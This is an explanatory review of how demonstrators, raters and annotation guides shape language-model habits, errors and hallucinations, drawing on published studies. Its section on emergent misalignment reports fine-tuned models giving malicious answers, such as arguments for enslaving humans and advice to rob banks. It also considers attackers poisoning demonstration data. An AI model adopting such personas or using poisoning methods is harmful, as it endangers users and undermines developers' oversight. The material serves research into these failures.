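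These experiments show that when a few people write most of the examples, they leave patterns that even a small model can use. The experiments can't show whether a chatbot would reproduce a writer's style, because BERT only chose between answers. But SFT directly rewards a model for predicting a writer's words, so it pushes the model more strongly to learn such patterns.

### Patterns that writers copy from the guide

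Some habits that seem to be the writers' own come from the people who instruct them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets that researchers use to test models. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the sample questions that workers saw. On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 60% of what the workers then wrote. In five datasets, it was more common in the workers' writing than in the samples. In Quoref, a reading test, 36% of the samples and nearly 60% of the finished questions used similar wording to ask for the name of a person or thing.

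Writers might share a pattern because it suits the task, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small trial with graduate students. The students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without sample questions in the instructions. The samples raised the share of questions about duration that began with "how long" from 38% to 68%, and the share that used Quoref's name pattern from 8% to 32%. The number of different patterns fell from ten to four on one task and from nine to five on the other. Ten people wrote five questions each, so each percentage is based on only about 50 questions, but the effects are large. The trial is close to an experiment that OpenAI left for later when it trained InstructGPT, which would have people write under different guides.

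The narrower wording also affected models. On six datasets, Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, an older language model, only on questions that contained the common pattern. The smaller version scored an average of 8.6 points lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger version 4.4 points lower. Today's assistants are far larger and probably understand varied wording much better, but they can still copy the pattern when they write, because the training loss still rewards it. LIMA used the same effect deliberately by giving the answers written for its training set a uniform tone.

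### Length, layout and tone in newer models

Some developers of open models publish a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can see when a habit appears. They can also add a habit themselves. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama assistant to answer in a natural, conversational tone suited to speech. Training on only 100 examples produced this tone in a high percentage of answers, and worked better than describing the tone in the prompt. This shows how easily SFT can transfer a tone, but a model generated the examples from Wikipedia, so the study doesn't show what tone hired writers pass on.

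SFT also has a large effect on which word an assistant chooses. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models from more than 20 developers 96 requests to answer with a single word, such as "Name a tree". "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. Asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh compared the stages of three open training pipelines and found that SFT moved models the most towards the common answers, while later stages changed little.

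The demonstrators did not necessarily supply these answers. Parikh cites two other analyses in which SFT amplified choices already present in the base model. Demonstrators at 20 companies are unlikely to have shared a preference for oaks, but confident, direct demonstrations could lead a model to give the answer that was already most probable more often.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, tracked the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") through training. People use it to correct a misconception, but chatbots often use it to reject a view that nobody has expressed. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did in a collection of human texts, although the people were answering different prompts. It became more common after SFT in all five families of open models, and more common still after preference training in the two families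 with published copies from that stage.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source of the same figure of speech, but says this is an inference. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that SFT contributes too. Training raised the rate from almost nothing, but ten of the 12 open copies still used the construction at about half the human rate or less, so the results do not explain the commercial models' overuse.

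In the preference data for two open models, the answers marked as better contained the construction more often than the rejected ones did, 15% more often for Tülu 3 and 27% for OLMo 2. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), GPT-4o, rather than a person, scored answers from 22 models for Tülu 3, and the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one. Model judges can also reward the construction where it serves no purpose. When Peng and colleagues removed an unneeded rejection and kept only the positive statement, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still favoured the original on average.

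Length and layout seem to depend heavily on preference training. Peng and colleagues review earlier research which found that reward models favour longer answers and lists. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined training pairs in which models had written both the better and the worse answer. In pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families, the two answers differed so much in length that a model could learn to match the length of the better answer instead of its quality. In an experiment in *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), preference training strengthened the same formatting features whether the prompt concerned Broadway, history or music.

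Averages can exaggerate how widely models share such a habit. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured 24 features of style in 13 models and found that headers were on average about 170 times as common as in the baseline text. One model, OLMo-Instruct, accounts for nearly all of that average because it used headers about 2,100 times as often as the baseline. The other 12 models averaged about eight times the baseline, which is still high, but the extreme figure reflects one developer's training rather than assistants in general.

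### Did African workers teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

In April 2024, the American investor Paul Graham wrote on X that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians objected. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported that some called him "blinded by the ripple effects of years of colonialism", and others worried about how his remark would affect international students. Nine days after Graham's post, Alex Hern's explanation in The Guardian was that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that ChatGPT's workers had supplied examples in that variety of English, so the system "writes slightly like an African".

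Hern's explanation covers demonstrators as well as raters, since he refers to workers who provided "examples of input and output". Willison (2024), a software developer who discussed the article on his blog, presented the explanation as a theory. It is right only if "delve" is unusually common in the workers' English and the workers passed the word on to the assistant.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked the first point in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries. They looked for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that had recently become much more common in biomedical abstracts, and found no variety of English in which these words were especially prevalent. But most of the collections contain only about a million words. In a much larger collection of mostly news text, "delve" in all its forms appears about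 four times per million words. A variety that used it twice as often would have about nine examples in a million words, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Imitation alone would require a very large difference, which the collections could reveal. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delve" and its other forms about 218 times per million words in the abstracts that Juzek and Ward had it write. If African workers had written all its demonstrations and the model copied their rate exactly, as the mixture formula predicts, the workers would have to use the word about 50 times as often as the news writers. If they had written only 30% of the demonstrations and everyone else used the word at the news rate, they would have to use it more than 160 times as often as the news writers. Low-temperature sampling can exaggerate a common habit, but it is more likely to suppress a word this rare.

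Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked "delve into" in a much larger collection of online news. The phrase appeared 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.7 in 2023. Malaysia, Hong Kong and India were among the places that used it most, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This counts against Hern's claim, but not decisively, because Hern wrote about business English rather than news. Ugwuanyi also doesn't say whether the country ranking excludes the years after ChatGPT's release, when some journalists may have been writing with it.

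ChatGPT's vocabulary has also changed faster than a dialect would. Juzek and Ward found that the later GPT-4o-mini used "delve" and its forms about a fifth as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did in similar abstracts. "Underscore" and its forms rose from 89 to more than 2,700 per million. OpenAI may have intervened or hired different workers, or raters may have grown tired of "delve", but the regional explanation does not predict that another word would replace it.

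### Looking for the source in training

Juzek and Ward found that most of the 21 words appeared far more often in ChatGPT's writing than in any of four large text collections, so its original training data probably doesn't fully explain the overuse. They also measured how well the base and chat versions of Llama 2 predicted human abstracts and ones ChatGPT had rewritten. The base model predicted the human abstracts slightly better, while the chat model predicted ChatGPT's better. Because the two versions share an architecture, this difference suggests that something in post-training contributes to the overuse.

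Both SFT and preference training happen between those two versions, so the comparison can't show which one caused the difference. Juzek and Ward report no evidence that fine-tuning data caused the overuse, but they searched only published text because OpenAI keeps its demonstrations private. So they didn't test the possibility that matters most here, that demonstrators used these words in their answers.

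Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The result was inconclusive. People disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI, and showed no clear preference in the other pairs. Some of the abstracts were also awkward because Juzek and Ward had forced ChatGPT to include certain words.

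### A larger test of raters

For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to two versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and the finished assistant, and compared the continuations. The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors did. A few of these words, such as "radar", probably reflect the topics of particular abstracts.

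Juzek and Ward then had the assistant write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They chose 30 pairs of about equal length in which one version contained many more of the words whose use had increased. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to say which version they preferred. After excluding nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they kept 4,039 ratings. The version with more of these words won 52.4% of the time.

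This result is less certain than it looks. The main significance test treats every rating as independent, although about 210 people each judged up to 20 of the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a statistical model that allows for this repetition, and again estimated the preference at 52.4%. But the test they report compares that estimate with zero instead of 50%, the value that would mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 56%, and the experiment can't rule out that people had no preference.

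"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits the theory badly. People chose the high-scoring version in only 46.6% of the pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% of the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out as a sign of AI, as "delve" had in the earlier study. They removed every version that contained "delve" or any of the other 20 words from that study, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about "delve".

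If the preference is real, it could still matter a great deal, because preference training can amplify a small difference in taste. For the objective in the first section, the best possible assistant satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b \mid x)} \, e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two answers to the same prompt and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their scores. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a difference in scores of $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. If $\beta$ is 0.05, training makes answer $a$ nearly seven times as likely relative to $b$ as it was before. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the factor is about 120. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the formula shows how raters with a barely noticeable taste could produce a conspicuous habit. Imitation can't do this at temperature 1, where it only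 reproduces the writers' own rate.

The experiment also can't show where such a taste comes from. It had no comparison group in Britain, the United States or anywhere else outside Africa and Southeast Asia, so the preference, if there is one, may be universal. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters anywhere might treat certain words as a sign of quality. No one in the study wrote an answer, so it can't show what African demonstrators would have taught a model. The two versions of Llama also differ in SFT, not only in preference training. Juzek and Ward consider SFT an unlikely cause, but later results from Parikh and from Peng and colleagues give reason to doubt that.

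### The objection from research on World Englishes

Ugwuanyi, who studies varieties of English around the world, objects to both the evidence about "delve" and the way people have argued about it. One list of ChatGPT's most common words ranked it ninth and another 36th, yet commentators singled it out and linked it to Africa. Hern called it "the final indignity" that African English now sounds like AI. Ugwuanyi argues that this treats African English as respectable only if it doesn't resemble a machine's. The association can also harm people if teachers or employers accuse them of using a chatbot because they write the formal English they learned at school.

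Ugwuanyi also cites a study of data workers in six countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, who felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms. Such rules would tend to remove regional English from demonstrations before training, so a worker's dialect may be less likely to reach the assistant than Hern supposed. Ugwuanyi thinks the workers' English inevitably has some influence, but does not measure it.

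The coding guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists features of Nigerian English such as "furnitures" and "I am smelling something burning". Because a dialect consists of more than one word, finding several of these features more often after SFT would be much better evidence of inheritance than a count of "delve". Their absence would prove less, because a writing guide or a reviewer could have removed them.

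The same preferences appear in other languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete news sentences and compared the results with the original endings. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. This suggests that the model has learned a broader habit of stressing the importance of things, rather than just a preference for certain English words. The habit could still have come from English, since one model could carry it over into its Finnish or Korean.

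### Which habits can be traced to whom?

The best-documented habit that writers pass on is wording that a small group repeats, as in the work of Geva and colleagues, though researchers have shown this in datasets and small classifiers, not in commercial assistants. Parmar and colleagues trace some repeated openings to the people who wrote the guide the writers followed. Tone also passes readily through example answers, but in the clearest test a model had written them.

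Raters are a more likely source of excessive length than writers, because people's preference for longer summaries explained part of the improvement in OpenAI's early work on preference training. Raters may also have encouraged hedging in InstructGPT and words such as "underscore" in later models, but neither link is well established. When GPT-4o replaces human raters, as in Tülu 3, an assistant's habit of using lists or "not X, but Y" may come from an earlier generation of models.

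Nobody has traced "delve" to demonstrators or to raters, in Africa or elsewhere. It is equally hard to tell which group em dashes come from. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still used about nine per 1,000 words when told to avoid them, and that rates differ between developers. It attributes this to post-training as a whole, including the demonstrations, the feedback and the default instructions. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* found that em dash use across 13 models averaged only 18% of the baseline, but the highest rate was 129%, for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The habit may therefore be strong in OpenAI's models and weak in most others.

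Some habits are too widespread to have come from any one company's writers. According to *Antislop* (2025), "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words in 66 of 67 models, and "muttered" in 55. The models may have learned these words from the same novels and fan fiction, or from one another's output.

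## What happens to the writers' mistakes, and can training discount them?

Factual mistakes are harder to notice in an assistant's answers than stock phrases, because a wrong date looks just like a right one. Demonstrators make factual mistakes when they misremember, trust a poor source or have too little time to check. The simplest consequence is that the model copies the mistake. Correct answers can also cause errors, by teaching a model to state facts it never learned. When many answers in one field are bad in the same way, training on them can change how the model behaves in other fields.

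### Copying a wrong answer

SFT trains the model on wrong answers the same way as right ones, so whether the model repeats a mistake depends partly on how many people made it. Ghiasvand and colleagues measured this with simulated annotators, who chose among listed options instead of writing answers. One annotator gave the correct label 90% of the time, and the other two each did so 10% of the time. Each question received a label from one annotator, so about 37% of the labels were correct. The researchers trained Flan-T5, a small Google language model, on these labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. The third column of the table is calculated from their design.

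| Test | Options | Share of labels on each wrong option | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 63% | 77.8% | 26.3% |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 32% | 71.3% | 43.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 21% | 71.6% | 61.4% |
| ARC | 4 | 21% | 64.8% | 53.7% |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 16% | 67.8% | 50.4% |

Each PIQA question has only one wrong option, so every mistake falls on it. That option was therefore a more common label than the right one, and the model did much worse than a coin toss. On the two tests with four options, the right answer was still the most common label, and the model lost only 10 to 11 points although nearly two-thirds of its training labels were wrong. The model lost more on RiddleSense, which has even more options, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

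People who write demonstrations don't choose from listed options, so they can be wrong in many ways, but they often make the same mistakes. Someone who gets the date of Norwegian women's suffrage wrong is more likely to write 1907 than 1926. For a question like this, the training data may look more like PIQA, which has two options per question, than like OpenBookQA, which has four.

Longer training makes a model copy more mistakes. When Ghiasvand and colleagues trained a smaller Flan-T5 on the mixed ARC labels for five times as long, its accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.1% as it memorised more of the wrong labels.

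A wrong demonstration does a different kind of damage if the base model already gives the right answer, because it trains the model to withhold information it has. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point in a 2023 talk on truthfulness, according to The Decoder.

### Correct answers that the model cannot support

Schulman's main argument was that even correct answers can teach a language model to make things up. He compared the model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure for using the graph. If the base model already has the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a demonstration that gives this genre adds no knowledge, but it teaches the model to answer with facts it has. Suppose another demonstration correctly names the spin-off film about Han Solo as *Solo*, but the base model's training data never mentioned the film. The model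 then has no more support for the correct title than for an invented one, so many such examples teach it to give plausible answers without evidence. Careful writers can't prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has.

Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a more general version of the argument. (Behaviour cloning is another name for imitating demonstrations.) If $h$ is information that the writer has and the model lacks, the best imitation gives each answer $x$ the probability

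$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random, according to the model's own estimates, and then answering as if that value were certain. Suppose a user asks when an office closes on Fridays. The writer knows it closes at four and says so. A model that gives five o'clock a probability of 70% and four o'clock 30% will usually reply "five". It will express no doubt, because the writer never did, so nothing in the answer shows that it is a guess. Gao points out that a well-informed writer also asks the user fewer questions. The model will copy that rate, although it needs to ask more often.

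Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short questions about facts in the public database Wikidata. They asked the model each question after each of ten different sets of sample questions, and collected 170 answers to each question in total. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, as happened with 36% of the questions. They then grouped the remaining facts by how reliably the model gave them, and fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size from each category.

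| Facts in the training set | All test questions: best stopping point | All test questions: 50 passes | Best-known facts: best stopping point | Best-known facts: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right at temperature 0 | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right at temperature 0 | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only at a higher temperature | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
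| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The training set in the last row contained only correct answers and none of the test questions. Yet after 50 passes, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the base model had always got right.

The harm came late in training. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes, before it had learned many of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from a mixed set made almost no difference if the researchers stopped training at that peak, but after 50 passes the unknown facts did harm in proportion to their share. In a regression across all the mixed sets, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every 10% of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every 10% that consisted of known facts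 it had learned. The effect also reached other kinds of question. For example, learning unknown facts about the locations of places went with more errors about who founded organisations.

This is a reason to be wary of training for a long time on small sets, which the developers of InstructGPT and LIMA did because people preferred the resulting answers. Gekhman and colleagues' numbers don't transfer directly, since the models, data and training settings differ. But a person comparing two fluent answers may not notice that the longer-trained model invents more facts.

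In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that training on unfamiliar questions teaches a model a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that fits all those questions about as well as possible without any knowledge of the correct answers. Under this hypothesis, the model falls back on that distribution when it is later given another unfamiliar question.

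Researchers tested this by training Llama 2 7B on two versions of a dataset of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version, the labels for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in the other, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right answer to familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread and the second's towards B and C. Only the labels on unfamiliar examples differed between the two versions, so those examples must have caused the difference.

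A second experiment, on the short trivia questions in TriviaQA, has a more direct lesson for demonstrators. Kang and colleagues trained three models:

- One learned the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Another learned to say "I don't know" to the questions that were unfamiliar to the base model. It said so increasingly often as the test questions became less familiar.
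- The last learned to say "I don't know" equally often, but to questions chosen at random. It said so at the same rate whether or not the question was familiar.

A writing guide that asks demonstrators to admit ignorance therefore solves only part of the problem. Demonstrators will write "I don't know" in response to questions they can't answer themselves. Unless those questions overlap heavily with the ones the model can't answer, the model will learn to express doubt in the wrong places.

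### Why a better-informed writer can make this worse

Suppose that a base model can correctly answer 50 of 100 questions. A generalist knows those 50 answers and ten others, and writes "I don't know" for the remaining 40. An expert knows 95, including the same 50, and writes "I don't know" for five. Of the 50 questions the model can't answer, the generalist has confidently answered ten (20%) and the expert 45 (90%). If Kang and colleagues are right about the blind guess, a model trained on the generalist's answers will guess at about 20% of unfamiliar questions, while a model trained on the expert's answers will guess at about 90%, even though the expert made no mistakes.

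Gekhman and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues that comes close to this comparison, although models wrote the answers. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers from a pretrained model, and another on answers from a version that could look up documents. The second copy was less factual, even though the model that wrote its training answers had better information. Ghosal and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on well-known facts produced a more accurate model than fine-tuning on obscure ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, based on work by Sun and colleagues. After a model learned new facts, the names in the answers it had learned became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

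This doesn't mean that developers should hire people who know less. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, the best training set contained facts that the model gave correctly only some of the time. It beat the set of thoroughly known facts by about three points overall, and by nearly ten on test questions about facts the model sometimes got right. An expert's answers should therefore be most useful where the base model has seen the right answer but doesn't give it reliably, perhaps because it has also seen a popular myth that contradicts it. They are riskier when they are full of details that hardly anyone has published.

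### Remedies for the knowledge gap

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy, but the best stopping point may differ between subjects, and a general assistant learns them all at once. A developer can also remove facts the model doesn't already know. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, this prevented most of the decline during long training and sacrificed almost no accuracy. They report that Meta took such findings into account for Llama 3 by aligning its fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned earlier.

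Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" reduces errors further. When half the facts in the training set were unknown to the model, PaLM 2-S answered every test question and got 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong, even with training stopped at the best point. After the researchers replaced the unknown answers, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, which is seven fewer right and 35 fewer wrong than before. Extended training also no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

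These experiments used answers of a few words, and Gekhman and colleagues leave longer text for future work. A longer demonstration may contain 20 facts, of which the base model can correctly recall 17, so "I don't know" would be a poor replacement for the whole answer. A practical alternative would be to question the base model several times about each factual claim in a draft and show the writer the results. The writer could then remove the three claims the model gets wrong or say that they are uncertain.

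Gao suggests closing the gap between writer and model by giving the model whatever the writer knows. He considers this impractical in general because people leave so much of what they know unstated. But prompts that include their source material, like some in Dolly and Project Stagecraft, come close to doing it. If an answer relies only on the attached text, the model learns to read and report that text. Schulman similarly recommended teaching models to look up and cite sources.

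Schulman thought demonstrations could show a model *how* to express doubt or challenge a false premise, but that it needs reinforcement learning (training on rewards for its own answers) to learn *when*. Kang and colleagues' experiments support him, provided the rewards are right. They trained Llama 2 with a reward of two points for a correct answer and a penalty of three for a wrong one. The model increasingly guessed at unfamiliar questions under a scheme that also deducted three points for declining to answer, but increasingly declined under one that deducted nothing. Declining was the right response in the second scheme, because a guess gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 60%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that post-training in practice resembles the first scheme, since it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

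Such rewards are hard to set from human ratings. As Schulman noted, raters may lack the information to check a claim, and their rankings show which answer is better but not by how much. A ranking may treat an answer with one invented fact and an answer with ten the same way, as worse than the alternative.

### Can bad advice in one field change behaviour in others?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including arguments for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. If the model had only copied its training data, it would have written unsafe code and otherwise behaved as before.

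Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each field, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

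Wang and colleagues traced much of this to a pattern of activity inside the model that is strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The base model had learned to continue the speech of many kinds of characters. Making one of the nastier ones more probable lowers the training loss because it makes bad car advice more likely, but it also makes everything else such a character might say more likely.

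To test how much bad data causes misalignment, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. The internal pattern had already strengthened when only 5% of the answers were bad, so a developer might detect the problem before it shows in the model's behaviour. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports dramatic losses in both accuracy and safety for GPT-4o when just 10% of the data was incorrect. However, it compared the results with GPT-4o before fine-tuning, and a loss of accuracy is a much more ordinary result than misalignment. In both papers, the risk depended on the kind of error as well as the share of incorrect data.

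The damage is also easy to reverse, at least in these experiments. A few hundred correct examples restored the model that Wang and colleagues had trained on insecure code, and good health advice worked almost as well as secure code. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found the same with 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical tutoring and financial summaries. Good examples from almost any combination repaired the model. Misalignment spread more within a task than within a subject, so bad medical tutoring affected financial tutoring more than it affected medical summaries. An auditor who finds a cluster of harmful answers in one subject should therefore also check similar tasks in other subjects.

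### Do ordinary human errors have this effect?

The datasets in these experiments are not much like what a careless demonstrator would write. A model was told to write wrong answers, and in the basic experiments every answer was bad. A careless person might make a mistake in one answer out of ten, in no particular direction, and the other nine would be evidence against the idea that the writer wants to harm the reader.

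Wang and colleagues also tested human-written data. They used about 5,000 poor solutions to mathematics problems, 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software, and almost 1,900 general questions and answers with other defects. After training on such data, GPT-4o produced some misaligned answers, but also a lot of garbled text. Among versions that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Good human data had nearly the same effect as bad, and the activity of the pattern linked to nasty characters hardly changed. Having GPT-4o lightly reword the human text before training reduced both the garbling and the misalignment. The cause was therefore probably the mismatch between human writing and the model's usual output, not the errors. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could have the full effect.

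Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated the patterns linked to misalignment. The text they found featured villains, coercion and cynical mockery. To turn the best matches into example answers, they had a model clean up each page without changing its content or tone, and write a suitable prompt for it. Training on these examples produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and at that level 32% of the answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. These raised the rate to 10.4% in Google's Gemma 3, with less than 10% incoherent. Existing sets of subtly harmful advice from Claude had produced rates of 17% to 35%.

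As far as Vetter and colleagues know, nobody has produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data. But a web page about a villain isn't a demonstration, even with a prompt attached, so the experiment doesn't show whether the synthetic examples worked better because a model phrased them or because they answered the question directly. Harmful answers that people deliberately wrote in a normal question-and-answer format might have the same effect as the synthetic ones, but no one has tried this.

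Copied mistakes and unsupported facts are therefore the more likely problems for a developer whose demonstrators are reasonably honest. The third danger, misalignment, becomes more realistic if an attacker joins the demonstrators or a vendor delivers thousands of bad answers that workers pasted from a chatbot. The pasted answers would share the model-written phrasing of the datasets that do cause misalignment, but ordinary chatbot mistakes are not as consistently harmful as the answers in those datasets.

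### Giving unreliable people less weight

A screening test keeps some unreliable people out before they start. REALM, a method from Ghiasvand and colleagues, is meant to discount them during training instead, using only a record of who supplied each label. It works for tasks with a fixed list of options, and the people in its experiments chose labels rather than writing demonstrations.

REALM gives each annotator a reliability $b$ between 0 and 1. It treats a label as if the annotator gives the answer the model predicts with probability $b$, and otherwise picks one of the $K$ options at random. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label, then

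$$P(\text{label}) = bp + \frac{1-b}{K}$$

Training minimises $-\log P(\text{label})$ by adjusting both the model and the reliabilities. To see what this does to the model, take the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment to the model's parameters $\theta$. Since $\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$,

$$-\nabla_\theta \log P(\text{label}) = -\frac{b\,\nabla_\theta\, p}{bp + (1-b)/K} = -\frac{bp}{bp + (1-b)/K}\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

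Ordinary SFT uses the gradient $-\nabla_\theta \log p$. REALM multiplies this gradient by $bp/(bp + (1-b)/K)$, which is, under its assumptions, the probability that the annotator did not guess. With four options, the weights are as follows.

| Model's probability for the label | Weight if $b$ = 0.9 | Weight if $b$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.004 |

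When the model gives a label a low probability ($p$ = 0.1), the label has about 18 times as much influence if it comes from the reliable annotator. When $b$ is 1 for everyone, all the weights are 1 and the method becomes ordinary SFT.

The reliabilities come from the same loss. Raising $b$ lowers the loss if $p$ is greater than $1/K$, so an annotator's reliability rises when the model gives their labels a higher probability than chance. This resembles a screening test based on agreement, with the model in place of the researchers' answer key, so it has a similar weakness. If the model gives a common myth a high probability, an expert who corrects the myth will be rated less reliable, and the correction will count for less. Even with a reliability of 0.9, a label gets only about a quarter of the normal weight if the model gives it a probability of 0.01.

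### How well does REALM work?

The main real-world test used four collections of crowdsourced labels for online comments and film reviews. On Wikipedia comments that might be personal attacks, with one label per comment, ordinary training reached 84.7% accuracy and REALM reached 92.4%. Training on correct labels would have reached 96.3%. On the three collections whose annotators varied widely in quality, REALM beat the best available alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points. REALM made no real difference on the fourth, whose trained raters were about equally good.

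These gains probably overstate the benefit for a typical project. For each collection, the researchers built the pool only from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. A developer that has screened its annotators will have fewer inaccurate ones for the method to discount.

In the simulations with one good annotator and two bad ones, REALM raised the largest model's average accuracy from 47.1% to 64.4%, compared with 70.7% when it was trained on correct labels. On PIQA alone, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 76.5%. The PIQA result has limited relevance to ordinary carelessness, because the bad annotators were right only 10% of the time on questions with two options, while someone who never read the questions would be right half the time.

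The PIQA results show that the method can favour one reliable person over a consistently wrong majority, presumably because the model leans towards the right answers before training. In a smaller version of the model, accuracy was about 66% when the reliability estimates adjusted quickly but around 40% when they adjusted slowly, because the model had learned the wrong labels before it could discount them. On a subject where the model starts out wrong, quick adjustment might give more weight to the wrong people.

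REALM ranked the annotators correctly in all the three-person simulations, but its reliability estimates were rough. On PIQA, it gave the reliable annotator a score of 0.28 instead of 0.9. The basic version also gives each person a single reliability score, which is a poor fit for a pharmacist who writes about both drugs and contract law and may be less reliable on one than the other. An extension learns a separate score for each task, and it also beat ordinary training in every simulation.

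### Why it doesn't yet work for written answers

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested models of up to 780 million parameters, far smaller than today's assistants, and acknowledge that the method doesn't cover free text. The $1/K$ in the formula is the chance of guessing any given label at random. With four options that chance is 25%, so guessing could well explain a surprising label. A written answer isn't chosen from a fixed list of options, so there is no $K$ to put in the formula.

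Treating every token as a choice from the whole vocabulary doesn't help. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model gives the writer's next token a probability of 0.01. The weight is then almost 1 for a writer with a reliability of 0.9, and still 0.98 for one with a reliability of 0.1. A random draw from 50,000 tokens would hardly ever produce a sensible word, so the formula assigns a low probability to guessing even for a very unreliable writer. But real mistakes are also fluent, such as the wrong year "1907" in a sentence about Norway.

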